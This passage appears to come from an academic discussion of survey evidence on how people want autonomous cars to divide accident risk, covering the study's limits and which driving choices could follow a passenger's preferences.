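Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended the work to almost 11,000 people in eight countries with different cultures and found strikingly similar answers. In every country, the vast majority weighed the chance of an accident against how bad it would be, rather than just minimising the chance, and the social dilemma disappeared. Participants gave cyclists no more consideration than their greater vulnerability justified. If people agree this widely, a developer could build one rule for sharing risk into all its cars, and few users would find it at odds with their own views.

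These answers may not hold for people who find such problems confusing, because only 1,807 of the 4,104 people who started the German study got both comprehension questions right and took part. The participants also faced no real danger. Holt and Laury's participants underestimated how cautious they would be with real money, and people who are generous with an imaginary car may likewise be less generous in a real one, especially when they are late.

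Also, the people shown the pictures were asked only how to divide a risk that already existed. An "Assertive" mode changes how much risk a car may create to save its passenger a minute, and a regulator can't get a figure for that from agreement about how to divide existing risk.

Some of a car's choices can still follow the passenger's preferences. Whether to take a chance on a road that is usually clear matters mostly to her, and a car with information about when her flight leaves and how anxious she gets could choose the route she would. It could also let her set a longer following distance than the standard one. A shorter distance would also affect the people in front of her, so the car should not go below a minimum that applies to everybody.
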